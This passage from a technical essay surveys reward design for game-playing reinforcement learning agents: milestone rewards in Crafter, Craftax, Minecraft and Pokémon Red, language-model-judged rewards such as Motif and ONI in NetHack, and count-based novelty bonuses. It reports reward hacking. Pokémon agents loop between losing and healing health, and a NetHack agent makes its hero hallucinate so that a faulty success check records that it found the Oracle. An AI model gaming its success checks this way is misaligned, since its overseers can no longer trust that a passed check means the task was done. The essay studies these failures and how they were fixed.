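which is the ordinary rule without shaping. When V starts at zero, W starts at Φ. The potential is therefore the designer's first guess at how good each state is. A good guess saves the agent a great deal of trial and error, and a bad one misleads it until experience corrects the estimates. The perfect guess would be the value of every state under the best policy, but a designer who knew that would hardly need to train an agent.

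The guarantee covers only the best policies, not the policy an agent reaches in limited training. Perhaps for this reason, designers often do without it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics projects have used simpler added rewards that can change the best policy.

### Achievements in Crafter and Craftax

In the survival game Crafter, milestones are the goal itself rather than hints towards another one. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) gives the agent a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. Some achievements, such as drinking water and defeating a zombie, are independent of each other, while others form a chain. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which it makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. The furnace is made from stone, which the agent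 needs a wooden pickaxe to mine.

The agent also loses 0.1 reward for every health point it loses and gains 0.1 for every point it recovers. Apart from discounting, these rewards telescope as shaping rewards do, so an agent can't gain reward by getting hurt and healing. The player has at most nine health points, so dying loses the agent at most 0.9 in health rewards, which is less than it earns for one achievement. There is no other penalty for death, although a dead agent can't unlock anything more. An agent that can reach only one more achievement should therefore unlock it even if doing so is certain to kill it.

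Repeating an achievement earns no reward, so the agent must keep pursuing new ones and survive long enough to reach them. Hafner observed agents building tunnels, bridges, houses and plantations, although no achievement requires a bridge or a house.

Hafner judged the agents by a different measure from the one they trained on. The Crafter score is a geometric mean of the success rates sᵢ (in percent) for the 22 achievements:

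score = exp(average of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0 to 1 percent improves this score about thirteen times as much as raising the rate for wood from 90 to 95 percent. In the agent's reward, the wood improvement counts five times as much as the diamond improvement. This difference affected the rankings. After a million steps, Rainbow had a higher average return than PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps (5.0 versus 4.2), but a slightly lower score (4.3 versus 4.6 percent). Hafner notes that an agent of limited capacity may master the easy tasks and ignore the hard ones. The best agent, DreamerV2, reached a return of 9.0, compared with 14.3 for expert human players and 2.1 for random play.

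Agents have since exceeded the human return within the same million steps. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the game to run about 250 times faster. A simple PPO agent then earned 90 percent of the maximum reward after training for a billion steps, which took less than an hour.

They therefore made a harder game, also called Craftax, with nine floors, more monsters, and spells and armour. At first they kept the reward of 1 per achievement. But monsters usually killed the agents soon after they entered the dungeon, so the agents learned to stay out. The designers then sorted the achievements into four levels of difficulty, with rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 8.

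An example shows why this could help. Suppose an agent has time either to unlock three basic achievements on the surface or to enter the dungeon, unlock one advanced achievement and die. With flat rewards, the agent earns 3 on the surface and 1 in the dungeon. With the new rewards, it earns 5 in the dungeon, which makes the dungeon the better choice. By setting the milestone rewards, the designer therefore also decides how much danger the agent should accept.

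Even so, no agent in the original experiments made progress on the two harder groups of achievements after a billion steps. PPO mastered most of the basic achievements, and a version with memory also unlocked some intermediate ones. The version with memory entered the dungeon most often, but it became worse at defeating zombies, which live only on the surface, and never grew and ate a plant. An agent with an extra reward for unfamiliar situations ate plants more often than any other, but earned less reward overall.

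By September 2026 an agent had got much further. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports a return of 162, 71 percent of the maximum, after 20 billion steps of training from scratch. The agent uses PPO and a recurrent network with 14 million parameters. It makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth dungeon level. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Matthews and colleagues had extended their training to 10 billion steps and gained very little.

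Cornelisse also measured what an agent can achieve by chance in Craftax. An untrained network played 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It placed a stone in about 1 percent of them and entered the dungeon in 0.4 percent, but 53 of the 67 achievements never occurred. An agent can only reach those by first learning from the 14 that did. Each update to the policy may bring new achievements within reach, which Cornelisse calls reachability. A milestone list therefore needs some entries that an untrained agent can reach by chance, and the others must be close enough together that a slightly better agent can reach the next one.

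Two difficulties remain even with a good list. Making armour takes time, during which the agent is exposed to monsters, and the armour only protects it later. Episodes can also last up to 100,000 steps, which makes it hard to work out which early decisions led to a late reward.

### From a log to a diamond in Minecraft

Researchers long used obtaining a diamond in Minecraft as the test of a capable agent. The route is a longer version of the one in Crafter. The player punches a tree for logs, turns them into planks and sticks, and builds a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The player uses the wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The player then mines iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts it into ingots in the furnace, and makes the iron pickaxe needed to mine a diamond.

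OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022) combined milestone rewards with imitation. OpenAI first trained a network to copy human players from about 70,000 hours of online video. It then improved the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Items needed in bulk earned little apiece, and items late in the chain earned more. The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its ten-minute episodes. An agent that started from random play with the same rewards made almost no progress, so the milestones were not enough on their own here.

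DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples, though the researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game. It learned a model of how the game responds to its actions and practised inside that model. In each episode, it received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from the log to the diamond.

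According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recorded play. The agent still learned from rewards for intermediate tasks, but a network predicted these rewards inside its learned model of the game. It obtained a diamond in fewer than 1% of test games.

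Language models have since gone well beyond collecting a diamond, using a different method. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The agents had iron tools after 14 minutes and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times. They received no list of items and no reward for each one. They wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a standard software library, so they did not have to learn thousands of mouse movements from the screen. The steps that Faldor and colleagues list on the way to the dragon do not include a diamond, which players do not need to finish the game.

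The comparison suggests that milestones substitute for knowledge that an agent lacks. DreamerV3 had to learn from scratch that wood from trees is used to make pickaxes, which a large language model's training text presumably describes many times.

### Levels, events and new places in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player catches creatures, trains them in battle and defeats a series of gym leaders. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play it and explained the results in a 2023 video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*. Two of the early rewards did not work as intended.

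One of Whidden's rewards was for screens that looked different enough from those the agent had already seen. The agent lingered near the start of the game, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing new pictures. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before giving the reward. Another reward followed the total level of the agent's team. When the agent happened to store a creature in the computer at a Pokémon Center, the total fell sharply, and afterwards the agent avoided the building, which is also where players heal their team. The fix was to stop penalising drops in level. As with the penalty for losing the key, a loss that does no harm in the game can still reduce the agent's reward.

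Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, built on this project, with Whidden as a co-author, and tested the rewards more systematically. Their agent earned reward in four ways:

- 2 for each event, such as a battle against an important trainer or a step in the story
- 0.005 for each new map position in the episode
- 2.5 times the fraction of its health that a creature recovers, summed over the team
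- 0.5 for each level of the team up to a total of 22, and 0.125 for each level beyond that

Each version of the agent was trained five times and compared with 30 games by skilled human players. The standard version beat the first gym leader, Brock, in 99 percent of test games and reached Cerulean City, the home of the second gym, in 85 percent. But it needed about 25,000 steps to get there, while the human players needed about 11,000.

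The agent did poorly when the reward for new positions was removed or made too large. Without the reward, it visited only 35 positions on average and reached no milestones. With ten times the reward, it avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, and beat Brock in only 4 percent of games. It also visited fewer positions than the standard agent, 3,284 compared with 4,275. One likely reason is that each event lengthened the episode by 2,048 steps, so an agent that skipped events had less time to explore.

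The reward for healing led some agents to repeatedly lose health and restore it. One version of the agent started with Bulbasaur, a creature that can drain health from its opponent. This agent learned to fight wild Zubats, which also drain health, in battles that went on almost endlessly. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent visited a Pokémon Center for one more reward. It healed 399 times per game on average, compared with 23 for the human players, and never reached Cerulean City. Some other agents fought near their starting town and went home, where the player's mother healed them.

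This loop increases the agent's total reward because the agent is rewarded for recovering health but not penalized for losing it. Crafter avoids this loophole by rewarding health gains and penalizing losses. Yet when Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, most versions of the agent did worse. They stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which also serve as restart points, so after a defeat they had to walk back from the first town. The agent only needed to visit each new Center once, so a milestone reward for the first visit might have worked better, but Pleines and colleagues did not test this.

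Event rewards were less prone to loops but had other side effects. Defeating Misty, the second gym leader, earned 2 points, the same as far easier events, and agents often walked past her gym and carried on with the story. When the agent could choose its first creature, it always took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Choosing a creature completes an event, and Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle.

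The discount factor explains this choice. With γ at 0.997, delaying a 2-point event by one step reduces its value by 0.006. Beating Brock also earns 2 points, but it happens more than 3,000 steps later, so its discounted value at the moment of choice is only about 0.0002. Saving one step therefore adds about 25 times as much value as beating Brock.

The level reward may have been unnecessary. Agents completed an average of 4.6 of the seven milestones without it and 4.2 with it, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much. The reward's clearest effect was on team size. It counted the levels of newly caught creatures, and agents that received it finished with about 3.5 creatures, compared with 1.6 for those that didn't. The level of the strongest creature was almost the same in both groups.

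By 2026, careful reward design had still not made training reliable. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents with heavily engineered rewards often repeat actions, use menus pointlessly or wander aimlessly. Their own system adds several safeguards against loops, and its goals are limited to leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival.

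### The knowledge that milestones require

A list of milestones can break a hopeless search into manageable ones, but the designer has to know the steps beforehand. The twelve items DreamerV3 was rewarded for are nearly a recipe for finding a diamond. The agent still had to learn from scratch how to find a tree, survive the night and dig for iron, but it didn't have to discover that building a furnace helps it get a diamond. Finding a diamond with such a list is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can explore than finding one with a reward for the diamond alone.

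The list of rewards also tends to grow. In Pokémon Red, a tree blocks the way to the third gym. To get past it, the player must obtain an item, use it to teach the move Cut to a suitable creature, and then use Cut on the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this, and none of the agents that Pleines and colleagues trained managed it. They conclude that the agent would need another reward for these steps, and that every added reward risks creating a new loophole.

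Milestone rewards also take work to set up, because a program has to detect each milestone. This is easy in Crafter because the game was built for research, but for Pokémon Red, the researchers had to find the relevant information in the memory of a simulated Game Boy. Little of that work can be reused for another game, unlike the rule that turns a score into reward.

These drawbacks are acceptable when the designer wants a particular result and knows roughly how to get there. The safest approach is then to reward each milestone once, give harder ones more weight, and check what the agent does when it can repeat or undo a step. Milestones are less suitable for finding out what an agent will discover by itself, since it has little incentive to look for anything that isn't on the list.

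An agent can avoid the need for a written list by learning from many goals at once. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a model that learns from ordinary gameplay videos by treating a later frame of each video as the goal of the earlier part. A person can then show the model a picture of, say, a finished wall, and it tries to reproduce that scene. This removes the need for a hand-written reward, although someone still has to choose the picture.

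## Rewards from a language model's judgement, compared with score in NetHack

A large language model is trained on text about many games, so it can often tell a good event from a bad one without a list of milestones from the designer. For example, it will usually rate opening a door above bumping into a wall. Researchers have turned such judgements into rewards. Some of their most detailed experiments were in NetHack, where they could compare the resulting agents with agents trained on the game's score.

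### NetHack's score and the research tasks

To win NetHack, a player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels and carry it back to the top. The score rises by 50 points for each new level in the upper dungeon, by 1 for each gold piece, and by more for killing tough monsters than weak ones. A player can therefore keep raising the score without getting near the Amulet. For this reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) also reports a second measure, which uses records of human games to estimate progress from the deepest level and the highest experience level the agent reaches.

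*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) opened the game to reinforcement learning research. Its tasks all use the same dungeon but reward different things:

- Staircase: find the stairs down to the next level.
- Pet: reach the stairs with the hero's pet alongside, for a reward of 100.
- Eat: keep the hero from starving.
- Gold: collect gold, for a reward equal to the amount.
- Scout: explore the levels of the dungeon.
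- Score: raise the game's score.
- Oracle: find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels, for a reward of 1,000.

In 2021 the NeurIPS conference hosted the NetHack Challenge, which *Dungeons and Data* (2022) describes as a contest between hand-written programs and deep reinforcement learning. The hand-written programs scored far higher, and no entry came close to winning the game.

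Five years later, Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 language models as players. Even the strongest, GPT-5, was still far from winning with 78 ready-made skills to call on, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. But on September 21, 2026, the newer GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026) explains in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that Astra wrote its own supporting software and could consult the game's source code. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) consider this win and earlier ones by programs to be narrow, helped by lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company's search software finds a path to victory within five minutes in nearly 80 percent of dungeons. Neither project compared rewards, so neither shows which reward makes a learning agent play well.

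### How Motif turns preferences into a reward

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses a language model to judge events in NetHack. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent plays the game and learns from a reward based on those judgements.

The method starts from the short messages that NetHack displays on 10 to 20 percent of screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected these from ten training runs of an agent that learned from the score, saving 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. From about 10 million observations they drew 500,000 pairs. They showed each pair of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was more likely to mean progress. The model could also answer that neither was better. One sentence in the prompt advised it to prefer agents that maximise the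 score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs".

Asking the language model about every step of training would take far too long, so the next stage is to fit a small neural network, the *reward model*, to its answers. The network reads a message m and produces a number r(m). These numbers imply a probability that message a beats message b:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

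If the network gives "You kill the newt!" a value of 2 and "It's solid stone." a value of 0, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to the language model choosing the first message. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the language model's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the language model chose the newt message and 2.13 if it chose the stone message. If the language model had no preference, the penalty is the average of the penalties for the two choices, which is smallest when the messages have equal values. Over many pairs, the network learns to give high values to messages that the language model usually chooses.

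Klissarov and colleagues then rescaled these values and changed them in two ways before giving them to the agent:

R(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy) is the median value, so the agent gets no reward for the less preferred half of messages. This removes a lot of noise but also some information. For example, kicking the kitten is among the least preferred events, but the agent is not penalized for it and gets zero reward, just as it does for a dull message.

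N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second newt that the hero kills therefore earns an eighth of the reward for the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. However often a message appears, its total reward stays below

1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.2

times the reward for its first appearance. An agent can't get rich by juggling a key under this rule, because each repetition soon pays almost nothing.

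Dividing by N(m)³ was essential, because without it the agent kept seeking out armour and weapons, which the language model rated highly but the agent had no actions to use. Klissarov and colleagues also tried counting without the language model, giving every message a value of 1 before dividing by the count, and that agent did much worse than Motif.

### The three agents

The central experiment compared three agents, trained on the score, on Motif's reward alone, and on the sum of the two. All three used the same base agent, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which is a PPO learner with a recurrent network. Its name is a joke that predates OpenAI's GPT-5. Results on the score task are averages over ten training runs.

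The agent trained on the score descended greedily through the dungeon, collecting points for new levels and gold. This was very risky because deeper levels hold stronger monsters, and the agent had gained too little experience to fight them. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, reached higher experience levels and lived longer. It also finished with a higher score, although score was not part of its reward. The agent trained on both rewards scored the most. It fought better than the score-trained agent and used that strength to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner than the agent trained on Motif's reward alone.

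The hero starts the game with a pet that fights on the hero's side, and most human players would spare it. The score-trained agent killed the pet in 99.4 percent of games. Killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points itself. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed the pet in 33.4 percent of games, though the rate had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across training runs.

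### Why the score-trained agent scored less

With the same network, the Motif agent played more carefully and scored higher than the agent trained on the score. Diving is therefore not the best way to earn points, and how the game awards points does not fully explain the dive. That leaves the other two causes of reckless play, discounting and a failure to discover the careful strategy.

Discounting may well contribute, since Klissarov and colleagues compared total scores rather than discounted returns. But their other tests show that the base agent often fails to discover behaviour that would earn it more reward. In two versions of the staircase task, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the third or fourth level and nothing before that. Any policy that sometimes gets there has a higher discounted return than one that never does, so discounting cannot explain a failure to get there.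 Yet the agent trained on this reward alone never succeeded, and neither did one that also received random network distillation, a popular bonus for unfamiliar observations. Agents trained only on Motif's reward made significant progress. The dive on the score task therefore seems to be at least partly a failure of learning.

The agent scored highest when the combined reward gave about equal weight to the game score and Motif's reward. Giving more weight to the game score lowered the agent's score, until it did no better than the agent trained on the game score alone.

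However, the comparison was unequal because Motif's reward drew on a language model's knowledge of NetHack and on messages that other agents had collected in runs of a billion steps each. The score-trained agent had neither. It might have learned to play carefully with a stronger algorithm or much longer training, but the experiment does not test either possibility.

The Motif agent lived longer even though the prompt never mentions survival. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to the language model's common sense, but the count in the formula may also matter. Nine descents in one episode add 450 points to the score. If each descent produces the message "You descend the stairs.", together they earn only about 1.2 times Motif's reward for the first. Killing nine different kinds of monster produces nine different messages, each with its full reward. Descending still leads to reward indirectly,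 because a new level brings new monsters and objects, but a hero who rushes past them collects little. Measuring how long the agent without a language model survived would help to separate the two explanations.

The comparison covers only one game and one base algorithm, and a sentence in the prompt names score, gold and descent. Motif's reward is therefore partly the score translated into a form that is easier to learn from, and its success is no evidence that an agent does well when it ignores the score altogether. When Klissarov and colleagues removed that sentence in one test, the agent still played well but scored significantly lower.

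A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of algorithm and actions also matters. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models to play NetHack with PPO, using the change in score as the only reward. Qwen-3.5-4B, choosing one key at a time, raised its average score from 36 to 335, but its average depth rose only from level 1.2 to 1.5. The same model, choosing among the 78 ready-made skills, raised its average score from 216 to 675 and its average depth from level 2.5 to 5.5. Training lasted only 264 updates, and Cupiał and colleagues do not report how the games ended. Still, the same reward led to a descent in one case and almost none in the other, so rewarding NetHack's score does not make every agent dive greedily.

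### The imagined Oracle

Motif's most surprising result came from the oracle task, on which no earlier agent had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on both Motif's reward and a task reward of 50, and it succeeded in about 30 percent of games. But when they watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level, even though the Oracle is at least four levels further down.

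The agent learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and then to kill it and eat the corpse. While the hero hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures. The agent also learned to approach a monster and stand beside it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the hero survived long enough, the monster would at some point look like the Oracle. The success check used only the displayed character, so it marked the task complete.

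Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*: two rewards lead to acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour together. Agents never found the trick when trained on the task reward alone, and Motif's reward by itself gave them no reason to look for the Oracle.

The term slightly understates the task reward's fault. The loophole was there from the start, and the agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it achieved nothing. Motif's reward made the agent strong enough to reach the loophole, which fits the warning from Krakovna and colleagues that better agents find flaws that weaker ones miss. Motif's reward may also have steered the agent towards the loophole, because the messages that the reward model rated most highly include prompts to eat a corpse. An agent rewarded for killing monsters and standing over their corpses will eventually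 eat a yellow mold, and the task reward then reinforces that behaviour.

So combining the rewards mainly made the agent more competent. That is still a good reason for concern, because exploration rewards are meant to do this. A designer who tests a task reward alone and sees no bad behaviour may discover the flaw only after adding an exploration reward.

Klissarov and colleagues got rid of the behaviour in two ways. First, they changed the check so that success counted only if the hero was not hallucinating. The combined agent could still solve this version, though less often, so it was capable of reaching the real Oracle. In a separate test, they kept the faulty check and reworded the language model's prompt. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the model which message was more likely to show improvement, and told it to comment on its uncertainty. The new prompt didn't mention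 hallucination, but the resulting agent still went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle as intended.

Only the corrected check is a reliable fix. The rewording shifted some of the language model's preferences, which changed the reward model, and the agent happened to settle on a different strategy. Nobody could have predicted this from the two prompts, and the next rewording might bring the trick back. On the score task, switching between the same two prompts made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this is because many styles of play can earn a good score, whereas the oracle task defines success narrowly.

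### Changing the style of play with a sentence

A designer can also use the prompt to shape the reward deliberately. Klissarov and colleagues trained three agents using prompts that differed only in one passage of advice to the language model. Each passage included things to avoid. For example, the advice for the gold collector was never to prefer agents that fight or go down the dungeon. The table compares each agent with one whose prompt had no advice, on the measure that the advice was meant to increase. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

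| Agent | What the prompt favoured | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold collector | Gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Going down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Monster slayer | Combat | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The descender changed least. The messages that rose most in its reward model's ranking were about doors, regained sight and swapping places with the pet, and none of the ten that Klissarov and colleagues list is about stairs. Dividing the reward by the cube of the count may also have limited the agent's descent, since it makes repeated descents nearly worthless regardless of the prompt.

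The monster slayer's prompt asked for combat without naming a target, and the language model applied it to the pet as well. Harming the pet was among the least preferred events under the default prompt, but with the combat prompt, the game's question "Really attack the little dog?" became one of the messages whose reward rose most.

These agents make it hard to attribute any one style of play to rewards from a language model. With the default prompt, they fought patiently and survived for a long time, but a different sentence in the prompt can make the same method reward greed or attacks on friends. The language model lets the designer describe the desired play in words, but the designer still has to describe it well.

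### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a collection of messages before training begins, and Klissarov and colleagues gathered theirs from agents trained on the score. Without a usable score, a varied set would be hard to collect, because a weak agent sees only a few kinds of event. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces ONI, a system that removes the need to collect messages beforehand by learning the reward while the agent plays.

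In ONI, the agent's new messages go into a queue for a language model on a separate machine. The model labels as many as it can, newest first, while the agent keeps playing. In a typical run, the agent took 2 billion steps in 19 to 20 hours, and the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04 percent of what the agent saw.

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to turn the labels into a reward. The simplest is a lookup table, which gives 1 for a message the language model has labelled helpful and 0 for any other, including messages not yet labelled. The second trains a network to predict the labels, so it can also reward helpful messages that the language model has not labelled. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. All three divide the reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode.

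The version that predicts labels matched Motif on the score and staircase tasks and did somewhat worse on the oracle task. When the agents learned from these rewards alone, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and number of places visited). The lookup table did almost as well, probably because the early game repeats the same few messages. But when Zheng and colleagues discarded 99 percent of the labels, the lookup table's performance dropped sharply, while the network's barely changed. Comparing pairs had no clear advantage, even though it can distinguish a good event from a very good one.

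Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could hack the oracle task and kept it as a test of exploration under sparse reward. A high success rate on it may mean only that the agent has learned to make its character hallucinate.

A smaller language model was enough for ONI. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with newer Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters did about as well as one with 70 billion, whereas larger models had led to higher success rates in the original experiments with Llama 2.

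Zheng and colleagues also tested a reward that uses no language model. It sums numerical representations of the words in a message, does the same for the words of the designer's goal, and rewards the agent according to how similar the two sums are. This reward came close to ONI and Motif on most tasks when it was divided by the cube of the count. Without that division, it failed completely on all three tasks where they tried it.

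This weakens the case that Motif succeeded through a deep understanding of NetHack. Early in the game, rewarding a variety of messages related to monsters, gold and stairs may be enough. Some selection is still necessary, since a version of Motif that had no language model and rewarded every message equally did poorly.

The language model was useful for goals that depend on more than vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues wrote two goals, one to collect gold without fighting and the other to fight without collecting gold. The goals share most of their words, and the word-matching reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically. With ONI's lookup table, one agent collected gold and the other fought.

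ONI therefore shows that the method can work without a collection of earlier games, but it adds less to the comparison between reckless and careful play. Its prompt again favoured agents that maximise the score. Its four measures of progress do not include how long the hero lived, so Motif is still the only evidence that a language model's judgement leads to a longer life.

Several members of the Motif team later used the same kind of feedback to teach separate skills. *MaestroMotif* (Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns each skill from a language model's judgements and a program that selects which skill to use. A designer can then reward fighting and descending separately and let the program determine when the hero is ready to descend.

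## Novelty as reward: counting what the agent has seen

Motif's reward already included a count, since each repeat of a message earned the agent less than the one before. A *novelty reward* uses a count without the language model's judgement. The agent earns more for reaching states it has visited less often, whether or not anything useful happens there. The designer doesn't have to list the good events in advance, but still has to decide what the agent should count.

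### The count bonus

The standard formula is

bonus = β/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the present visit, and β is the weight of the bonus, as before.

The square root comes from statistics. Suppose a chest gives 0 or 20 points with equal probability, and the hero estimates its average reward by averaging the rewards so far. Each reward is 10 points away from the true average of 10. The variance of a sum of N independent rewards is N times the variance of one, so the typical error of the sum is 10√N. Dividing by N to get the average leaves an error of 10/√N, so the hero has to open the chest four times as often to halve the error. A bonus proportional to this error therefore raises the agent's value estimates most for the states it has visited least.

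| Visits N | Typical error of the average | Bonus β/√N, with β = 1 | Bonus β/N, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last column shows a bonus that fades too fast. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reviews the theory. In 2008 Strehl and Littman proved a limit on how far an agent with a square-root bonus can fall short of the best policy. A year later Kolter and Ng showed that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can give such a guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

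Motif's reward shrinks even faster, because it is meant to prevent repetition. A count bonus should instead keep the agent returning to a state until it has learned the state's value. Over 100 visits, the square-root bonus adds up to 18.6 times the first reward, compared with 1.2 times for Motif's.

### Pseudo-counts

Counting works in a dungeon with a few hundred rooms, but screens in an Atari game rarely repeat exactly, so almost every state has N(s) = 1 and earns the same bonus. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count* derived from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible screen and updates those probabilities after each frame. Seeing a new screen changes its probability much more than seeing a familiar screen again.

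Let ρ be the model's probability for a screen, and ρ′ its probability after seeing that screen once more. Suppose the model behaves as if it had seen the screen N̂ times in n̂ frames. Then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the model only counts, the formula returns the true count. For example, after 3 visits to a screen in 10 frames, ρ is 3/10 and ρ′ is 4/11. The numerator is 3/10 × 7/11, or 21/110, and the denominator is 4/11 − 3/10, or 7/110, so the pseudo-count is 3. A model that generalises can also give a positive pseudo-count to a screen the agent has never seen, because similar screens have already raised that screen's probability.

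Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, and it stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position throughout, as it should. But the pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were about 140,000 for the start and 1,285 for the far side.

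The model also has to learn more and more slowly, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out. If the model always moves the probability of the latest screen 1 percent of the way towards 1, the formula simplifies to N̂ = 99ρ. The pseudo-count then never exceeds 99, so the bonus stops falling however often the agent returns.

For their main experiment, Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). The agent receives 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1, so the first sighting brings far more reward than any later one. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, the agent learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. By 100 million frames, one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. The bonus accounts for only part of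 the gain over earlier agents, because the researchers also changed how the agent updated its value estimates, which helped with or without a bonus.

### What counts as the same state

A density model implicitly determines which screens are treated as similar, but other methods do this explicitly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one by Tang and colleagues that converts each state into a short code and counts how often each code occurs, so states with the same code share a count.

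If the description is too detailed, trivial changes count as new. For example, if the dungeon screen includes a clock, a hero who stands still for 1,000 steps sees 1,000 different screens and earns the full bonus for each. Moving water and flowers had the same effect in Whidden's Pokémon Red project. If the description is too coarse, it leaves out real discoveries. If it records only which room the hero is in, the agent earns no more for picking up the key than for crossing the room again.

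In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze to test the first problem. Each piece of wall took on a random colour at every step, the maze changed with each episode, and walking into a wall ended the episode. Novelty was the only reward. An agent that compared screens through an untrained network learned to avoid the walls but did not explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares kept producing new screens. An agent with random network distillation, a bonus based on prediction error, did not explore either.

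They solved this by training a network to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. The colours of the walls don't help with this task, so the network learned to ignore them. When novelty was measured on the network's output, the agent followed each branch of the maze to its end and then backtracked, sometimes for dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored one. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that in some games an action has no visible effect until several steps later, and a network that compares only consecutive screens may discard those effects.

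*NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite failure. The experiment measured novelty on several kinds of simplified screen description. With two of the most compact, all states looked so similar that the novelty reward quickly fell to zero and the agents never solved the tasks.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, used a much cruder description. They converted each Atari screen to greyscale, shrank it to 11 by 8 pixels and kept only eight levels of brightness. All screens that looked identical after this treatment belonged to one *cell*. They found these settings by trial and error. A year later, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, automated the choice by giving each candidate setting a grade:

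grade = H/√(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells into which the setting divides a sample of recent screens, T is the desired number, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. Producing four times the desired number of cells halves a setting's grade. The program repeats the search as the agent reaches new parts of the game. The search removes the need to tune the description for each game by hand, but the grade does not measure whether the differences that remain after shrinking matter for play.

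### Lifetime and episodic novelty

The count can cover different periods. *Lifetime novelty* compares a state with everything the agent has seen in training. *Episodic novelty* compares it only with the current episode, so the count returns to zero whenever the game restarts.

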